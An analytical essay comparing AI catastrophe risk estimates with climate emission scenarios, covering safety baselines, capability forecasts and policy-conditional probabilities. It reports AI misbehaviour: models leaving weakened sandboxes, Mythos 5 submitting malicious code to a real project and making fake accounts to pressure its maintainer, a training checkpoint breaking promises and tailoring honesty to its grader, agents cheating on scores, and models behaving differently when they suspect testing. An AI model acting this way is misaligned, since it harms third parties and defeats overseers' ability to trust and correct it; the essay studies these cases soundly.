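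Companies can also withdraw a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whatever its rivals did. In November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic unsafe and included this decision among its complaints. A January baseline that included the promise would have been wrong within weeks. A strict modeller might have left the promise out anyway, as the Medium scenario leaves out pledges, because nobody could make Anthropic keep it.

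Climate modellers put such reversals in a separate High scenario. A rough equivalent for AI might look like this:

| Measure | Current-policy baseline, December 2026 | Plausible rollback |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Talks, a code of practice and requests for information | Testing inside companies turns out to be exempt research |
| US federal policy | Voluntary access before release, with occasional intervention over hacking | A president revokes the order, as in January 2025 |
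| Safety frameworks | Companies test for dangerous capabilities and sometimes hold a model back | Companies loosen their frameworks when a rival gets ahead |
| Outside assessors | METR at Anthropic, four organisations at OpenAI | Companies let the agreements lapse |
| Training methods that reduce known failures | In use | Mostly survive, because developers still know how to apply them |

The EU has also considered some rollback. According to Lawfare, the proposed Digital Omnibus package would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but leave the powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

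The entry in the last row of the table is comparable to solar factories, which would still exist if every government ended its subsidies. A company that stopped caring about safety tomorrow would still have better-behaved models to start from than it had in 2022. But an assessor loses access as soon as the company cancels it, so the measures that depend on someone checking would end first.

### Whether safety work is like cheap solar power

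Solar power lowered expected emissions because it became cheap enough for people to buy for their own reasons. Safety work could lower the expected risk from AI in a similar way. Customers don't want an agent that breaks into computer systems, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent it.

Anthropic tests whether its models use credentials or files from outside a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, in 3.1%. Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 3.3%, so the improvement isn't limited to one model. Shah predicted in 2019 that researchers would notice small failures and fix them, and these results roughly fit that prediction. The figures don't show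 whether Anthropic removed the cause or trained away one symptom.

Safety research may also be getting cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, flattery, power seeking and following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the score and tried again.

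The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of tests for the same failure with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives 40%, and closing none of it on one test gives zero regardless of the other result. They also excluded methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

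On all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience for their own ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that had one. At the paper's price of about $4 per agent-hour, a full search costs less than $1,000 plus training compute, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

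The contest wasn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded the cases they detected.

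A more serious limit is that somebody had already worked out how to measure each failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) deals with research that has no such test and whose results people have trouble judging. AI agents doing this research could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with a mistake in it that nobody notices, and developers would be wrongly confident in the model's safety. Cheap agents are likely to make rapid progress on reducing flattery and much less on determining whether a model would take over if it could, which is what the default-catastrophe claim is about.

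Even a real fall in the rate of bad behaviour needn't lower the risk. Something like the Kaya identity shows why:

Expected harm = number of tasks × share of tasks with a harmful action × average harm per harmful action

*Overview*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, says that destructive actions fell to 0.8% in the company's tests, from 25% two generations earlier. That is a 31-fold drop in the rate. But according to the same report, the consequences are more severe when a more capable model misbehaves. If people gave the new model ten times as many tasks and each bad action did four times as much damage, expected harm would rise, because the fortyfold increase would outweigh the 31-fold drop. Solar power doesn't have this problem, because building a solar farm doesn't increase the emissions from each ton of coal still burned.

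Progress isn't uniform either. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which came between the two models in the sandbox comparison, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

### Tests that models recognise

An AI model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched, whereas a solar farm's output is the same whether or not anyone reads the meter. Newer models more often think they are being watched. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave an early version of Mythos 5.2 an alignment test. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

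An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios too, and always behaved well when it did. All the misbehaviour would then come from the other 4%, so an overall rate of 3.1% would mean that the model misbehaved in more than three-quarters of the scenarios it took to be real. If suspicion made no difference, the true rate would be 3.1%. The extreme case is surely too pessimistic, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, but the sandbox result alone can't rule it out.

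A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse, since attacking a pretend target hurts nobody. According to Anthropic, the instructions in its own incidents described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude may have thought from those instructions that it was taking part in an exercise.

The UK institute's own accident makes this excuse less convincing. In July 2026 it set AI models a cyber security challenge with internet access on and misuse filters off. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. It submitted malicious code to a real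 software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The institute later replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So a mistaken belief that the target was fake doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, which is consistent with the sandbox figures, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

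The conditions were unusual because Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, and ordinary customers get a version with more safeguards. But a claim about default catastrophe is mostly about what happens when safeguards fail or someone leaves them off, and here government testers had deliberately left them off. After the testers noticed the attacks, they began to build real-time monitoring into their tests, which is also ordinary safety work.

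Records of real use are better evidence than tests, because a model in real use has less reason to think it is being tested. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in use found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions, all of it aimed at finishing the user's task, and found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight. This is reassuring about the present but less informative about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, since Bostrom and Cotra would expect such a model to leave a clean record.

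Ordinary safety work is probably reducing the misbehaviour that developers can see, and at low cost. We would need to know that hidden misbehaviour falls along with it before saying that safety work also reduces the chance of catastrophe, as solar power reduced expected warming.

### A training run without safety training

Ideally, researchers would measure how much safety work helps by training one model without any and comparing it with a model that had the usual amount. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, came closest to studying a model without safety work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to make o3 more capable and included no safety training.

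They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what people intended or to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. These normally look identical, because the grader normally rewards what people intend. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They had another model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers describing, for instance, a grader that prefers one style of computer code and users who prefer another. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared them:

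Gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the grader prefers the alternative

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's taste. Both parties need to be described, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might infer that users share it and adopt the style to please them.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three matters of style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU regulations. They used 36 altered copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

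The researchers also tested the model's honesty, because using the wrong kind of quotation mark is harmless. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
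|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so reading that the grader rewarded completing the task barely changed its behaviour. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest 91% of the time. Its honesty had come to depend on what it expected to score well, a small version of what Cotra called playing the training game.

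The experiment doesn't show how much safety training would have helped, because it compared early and late stages of training and had no matching run that included safety training. It also covers a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and reading the documents may have changed the model in ways nobody checked for. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge all of these limitations except the missing comparison, which wasn't part of their question.

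Catastrophe would require much more than this result shows. A model that aims for a high score is fairly easy to manage while people control the scoring. In Cotra's story, it becomes dangerous when it can seize that control, which o3 had no chance to do in the experiment. Bostrom's treacherous turn instead requires a model that satisfies its grader in order to protect some other goal. The measurement can't distinguish such a model from one that pursues a high score for its own sake.

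The run left out safety training. No leading developer plans to release a model without it, so the run has the same fault as RCP8.5 when used as a forecast. It also produces a strong signal, as RCP8.5 does, because leaving out safety training probably makes an effect like this one easier to see.

Weaker signs of the effect appear in models that did go through ordinary safety work. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, the model's internal activity showed awareness of a grader that nobody had mentioned. They also cite METR, which detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. A current-policy baseline should therefore include the effect, though nobody has measured its strength.

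### Warnings that change the baseline

Much of what now belongs in the baseline is there because somebody gave a warning. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. By the start of June the European Commission had an agreement for access to the model, and a day later Trump signed the American order, according to PPC Land. Mondaq says the arrival of such models prompted the change in policy by an American administration that had consistently resisted anything that might slow AI down.

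This makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. Suppose someone in April put the risk of a disaster at 10% under that month's policies, and the warning alarmed governments into changes that cut the risk to 6% by December. Both estimates are right for their dates, and the warning led to the reduction. But a critic who judges the warning by December's policies will say it exaggerated the risk by two-thirds. If the critic persuades governments to relax those policies, the risk goes back up.

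Putting a date on the baseline solves part of the problem. Cotra's essay describes practice in 2022, and a reader should judge it against that year even if companies have since adopted some of the measures she wanted. A date helps less with a forecast, because the forecaster has to guess how people will react to it. Someone who expects a warning to be heeded should give a lower estimate of the risk than someone who expects it to be ignored, and the lower estimate may be less likely to get attention.

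It is also hard to say which measures a warning caused. Governments might have acted on Mythos without Anthropic's help once criminals had a similar model. Even with decades of price data, climate modellers can't say exactly how much of the fall in solar prices came from policy.

Warnings can also weaken a baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer incidents and a few months later faced possible investigations and fines. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the Commission can punish a company that refuses to answer its questions. But the Commission first has to know that there is something to ask about. If other developers decide that keeping quiet is safer, the public record for 2027 will contain fewer incidents, and whoever updates the baseline could easily mistake that for progress.

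## Whether AI progress has been over-projected or under-projected

RCP8.5 went wrong partly because coal use didn't grow as its designers had assumed. In claims about AI catastrophe, the corresponding driver is capability, and most forecasters have lately underestimated it.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

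| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
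| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast missed by even more. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

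These six misses are not independent evidence, because if the underlying technology improves faster than people expect, scores in mathematics and programming will both beat their forecasts. Eighteen months is also a short period, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. But the errors are nearly all in the same direction, and they include errors in forecasting revenue, which a developer can't raise by training a model on the test questions.

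The nearest AI equivalent to RCP8.5 may be *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which capability rises especially fast. Unlike RCP8.5, it was also the course of events its authors thought single most likely. Todd reports that progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The leading AI company in *AI 2027* earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. A deliberately aggressive AI scenario has been only a little too fast overall, whereas energy emissions grew more slowly than in most of climate modellers' published no-policy scenarios.

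Earlier AI forecasters made the opposite mistake. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, quotes the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicting in 1965 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The site collects only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often people were right. It does show that leading researchers could be too optimistic by decades, and some of today's sceptics may be overcorrecting for those errors.

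### What the time horizon measures

METR, the nonprofit that also assesses developers' safety, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models.

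The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. By November 2026, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues:

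Horizon after t months = horizon now × 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

This works out at roughly a tenfold increase each year.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours. It fails half the test tasks of that length, and most of the test tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody agrees what a correct answer is. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models have improved on tasks that are hard to score, but people remain ahead on some of them.

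Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's graph often take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested that idea more directly by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores on the same index of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

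The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which could be described as a 17-fold rise in successes, a gain of 39 percentage points, or a 40% fall in failures. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability whose steps are all the same size, as degrees Celsius are. Without one, the claim that progress is "exponential" depends partly on the choice of unit. The change is a large improvement in any unit, but even the best agent fell short of the professional on most of the projects.

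### Why a steep trend may not last

Coal use was also growing fast when modellers built RCP8.5. It rose by about half worldwide between 2000 and 2010, or about 4% a year, with most of the growth in China. RCP8.5 has coal use rising almost tenfold over a century, which takes only about 2.3% growth a year, so the modellers could have thought they were being restrained. Coal use then hardly grew between 2010 and 2020.

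Time horizons grow so quickly that a change in the doubling time soon makes a large difference. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 1,050 hours by June 2028, or six months of full-time work. At the earlier rate of one doubling about every seven months, the horizon in June 2028 would be about 180 hours, or roughly one month of work.

Shortages are more likely to slow AI than cheaper substitutes are. Coal lost ground partly to cheaper ways of making the same electricity, but nothing similar is undercutting more capable AI. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030. Slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging limit that growth.

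Money could also run short. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year, but commitments on this scale assume that growth stays high for a long time. Investors have become less sure that it will, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

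METR's figures don't yet show a slowdown from any of this. One might not appear for a while, because developers usually arrange the computing power for a model well before anyone can test it.

### Whether AI could speed up its own development

Power and chips would matter less if better software could replace more hardware. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

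Chan and colleagues extend METR's trend to suggest, tentatively, that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months. They add that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously", but they don't predict it by 2028.

Their analysis of what would follow full automation uses a simple model:

Growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, λ measures how much progress extra research labour brings, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. Better software supplies more automated researchers. If λ is larger than β, those researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty, so progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues use averages from past data, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling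 takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

The result is sensitive to the ratio λ ÷ β, which is about 1.4 with these averages. Past data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three the 90% range extends below 1. With a ratio of 0.9 and the same β, the nine doublings would take about four and a half years, and by the end progress would be about half as fast as at the start. The past data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have needed more hardware. Chan and colleagues point this out and list other possible obstacles, such as training runs that take three months or more.

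Their 17-month scenario therefore assumes full automation and no shortage of computing or data. Chan and colleagues also use the phrase "business-as-usual AI progress", which seems to mean the rapid but fairly steady improvement of recent years. Anyone who uses that as the baseline assumes that the trend will continue.

Some direct evidence of acceleration exists, but outsiders can't check most of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. It observed no bottleneck. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence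 METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Critics of RCP8.5, by contrast, could look up how much coal it assumed.

### Whether anyone needs to know the route

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reject the whole line of reasoning. They overstate Chan and colleagues' paper when they write that it predicts full automation by 2028, but their main objection doesn't depend on the date. They argue that nobody can give a precise roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as generally capable as a person, because anyone who could would have built it already. If people don't know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, they ask, why expect their machines to work it out? They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of doom should be "vanishingly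 slim". Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that superintelligence is many key innovations away, if it is possible at all.

Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that Chan and colleagues leave the route vague and that an unforeseen obstacle could block it. They also fairly call the claim that AGI is imminent "highly uncertain". But an outcome can be highly uncertain without being very unlikely, and they give no further argument for such a low probability.

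Hattiangadi makes the same argument in a video. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that it would justify dismissing every technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that not knowing the route to a technology is weak evidence about how long that route is. But one example can't show how often people find such routes, and plenty of promised technologies never arrived.

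AI's own record is stronger evidence against the objection. Researchers once thought that someone would have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. Language models instead developed a way to represent meaning while learning to predict the next word, as Robert Wright describes in a book excerpted in Fortune (2026). AI has also solved open mathematical problems without mathematicians having to show it how. Before each advance, a sceptic could have truthfully said that nobody knew how to build a machine that could do it.

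In both cases, though, training had a definite target, such as the actual next word or a correct answer. The objection is stronger where such a target is missing, as with METR's request for useful new tests. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cautions that results in mathematics don't by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

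*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system we would have to model to build it. Higher test scores can't refute that argument. But the default-catastrophe claim may not depend on AGI in this sense, since a system much better than people at research and hacking could be dangerous even if it lacked some part of human intelligence.

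### Faster progress and greater harm

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were mostly right about its economic effects. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. AI's abilities can therefore exceed forecasts by a wide margin for at least a year or two without large economic effects.

Predicting extinction from capability requires even more assumptions. The system would have to pursue goals that its developers didn't intend, their safety measures would have to fail, and people would have to lose the ability to correct it. A score of 94% on a mathematics test is little evidence that any of these would happen. Someone who in 2024 predicted rapid progress and gave a high probability of catastrophe has been right about the progress, but the rest of the estimate needs its own support.

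Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. In 2022 Cotra thought slower progress would leave more time for safer methods, and she now has less reason to expect that extra time. Anyone whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe assumed 20 more years of safety research should raise it if they now expect five, unless they think AI will speed up that research enough to make up for the lost years. Judging by the record, people who had already assumed the pace of *AI 2027* have no such reason to raise their estimates and can, if anything, allow a little more time.

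## AI risk estimates under different policies

When someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%, part of that number is a guess about politics. Governments and developers might do much more about safety than they do now, or much less, and the risk would presumably differ. A single probability averages over these possibilities:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(policy) × P(catastrophe given that policy)

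For each policy, one multiplies the chance that the world ends up with it by the chance of catastrophe if it does, then adds up the results. "Policy" here includes developers' own safety work as well as laws. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Policy | Chance of this policy | Risk under this policy | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effort | 5% | 60% | 3 points |
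| Current policy | 75% | 15% | 11.25 points |
| Strong policy | 20% | 4% | 0.8 points |
| All three | 100% | | About 15% |

Someone with these beliefs thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If they tell a journalist that the "default" risk is 60%, they are describing a future with no safety effort, which they consider very unlikely. Readers who take the 60% as a forecast will overestimate the risk fourfold. They will also give new policy too much credit, because strong policy lowers the risk by 56 percentage points compared with no safety effort, but by only 11 compared with current policy. Existing laws and safety work account for the other 45.

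The total risk is almost the same as the risk under current policy only because the small chance of a much worse future happens to offset the larger chance of a somewhat better one. If the chance of no safety effort were 15% and the chance of current policy 65%, the total would be nearly 20%. An unlikely policy can therefore change the forecast considerably even if it is not the default.

### When governments react to danger

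The difference between two rows measures the effect of a policy only if the rows are otherwise alike. They may not be, because governments are more likely to adopt strong policies after AI has frightened them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the risk is 40% under current policy and 20% under strong policy. If it is easy, the risk is 4% under current policy and 2% under strong policy. Strong policy halves the risk either way. Suppose also that hard alignment causes alarming accidents, so governments adopt strong policy 80% of the time if alignment is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. The risk is then about 16% in the futures with strong policy and 11% in those without it. A reader who compared only these two figures would wrongly conclude that strong policy increases the risk.

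The averaging formula still gives the right total risk. But a policy's value depends on how much the risk would change if governments adopted it and everything else stayed the same.

### Estimates with a stated assumption

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten. He said this allowed for people making more effort as the danger grew. His estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed "business as usual", with no change in concern or spending, but he thought that would overstate the chance of an actual catastrophe. His one in ten is therefore comparable to the total in the table above, and an estimate that assumed business as usual would be comparable to the row for current policy.

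Shah's estimate of about 10% leaves out extra work by longtermists but includes everyone else's response. It also averages over gradual and sudden AI progress. If progress came in a sudden jump, Shah would put the chance of doom at 70%, though with much less confidence than in his other estimates. The two figures imply that he gave a sudden jump at most about a one-in-seven chance, because 70% of anything larger would exceed 10%. Someone who expects a jump could accept all of Shah's reasoning about gradual progress and still estimate a risk several times higher.

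Shah reports that Paul Christiano, another of the optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2019, thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5%. The effort would therefore reduce the expected loss by five percentage points, whichever figure is treated as the default. Lost value isn't quite the same as the probability of extinction, since a 20% chance of losing half the future's value would also count as a 10% loss.

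Other forecasters have specified the speed of AI progress but not the policy response. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The table gives the experts' median estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years.

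| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. The estimates still depend on policy, because the forecasters had to guess how governments would react. They broadly agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

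The same experts estimated a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released. The Forecasting Research Institute could approximate the policy table by also asking experts for the risk of catastrophe with and without such a restriction.

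### Estimates with no stated policy

The most widely quoted survey of AI researchers doesn't mention policy in its main question about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of this survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted for AI Impacts in 2023. One version of the question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers.

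Some respondents probably took the question literally, as a request for a forecast, and averaged over everything governments and companies might do. Others may have pictured what would happen if nobody intervened, and the results don't distinguish between the two kinds of answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 5% that people still quote dates from 2023, although the group surveyed researchers again in 2024.

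*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same question with an added assumption. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk about the book at Harvard in March 2026, and Greg Kestin, a physicist there, questioned him. Before and after the event, they asked the audience to estimate the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The assumption excludes most new regulation but lets the companies do as much safety work as they like.

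Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer was 50% before the event and 70% after it. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from one range's midpoint to another's.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added assumption may have raised the estimates, but they list several other differences that could also help explain the gap between 5% and 50%. Their audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, most weren't AI researchers, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023. A better test would give half of one group the original question and the other half the version with the assumption. The difference in their answers would show how much intervention people had been counting on.

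Individual experts' figures, often called "p(doom)", usually reach the public with even less explanation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. It cautions that such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how institutions will respond, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some broader catastrophe.

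The same list puts Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at more than 95%. If this is his forecast, it leaves less than a 5% chance for everything that might save people, including the international ban he campaigns for. If it is his estimate of the risk assuming nobody stops the developers, he could give the same number and still think a ban quite likely. He might recommend the same policy in both cases, but he would rate its chances very differently.

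The list gives Christiano's estimate as 46%, compared with the 10% he gave in 2019. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because the earlier one was a share of the future's value and the list doesn't define the later one. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He seems to have become more worried, but calculating by how much from these statements would be a mistake.

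That month CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported another estimate in its headline. The word "could" makes it unclear whether this is the chance that AI will kill all humans or only the chance that it will become able to, though the researcher presumably meant the first. The headline also doesn't include what the estimate assumes governments will do.

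Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10–20%, says that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him alongside several other experts' estimates. Separate guesses for each of the three policies can still be useful, even if they seem falsely precise. Two people who both answer 15% might disagree completely about whether regulation would help, and a single figure from each would not show this.

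### Counting a ban as a way to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build policy into the estimate from the start. These three philosophers describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- In a cultural plateau, people ban the research that would make it so powerful.
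- In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- In the oversight story, people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so one can multiply the chances of failure together. Each chance assumes that the earlier stories have already failed:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

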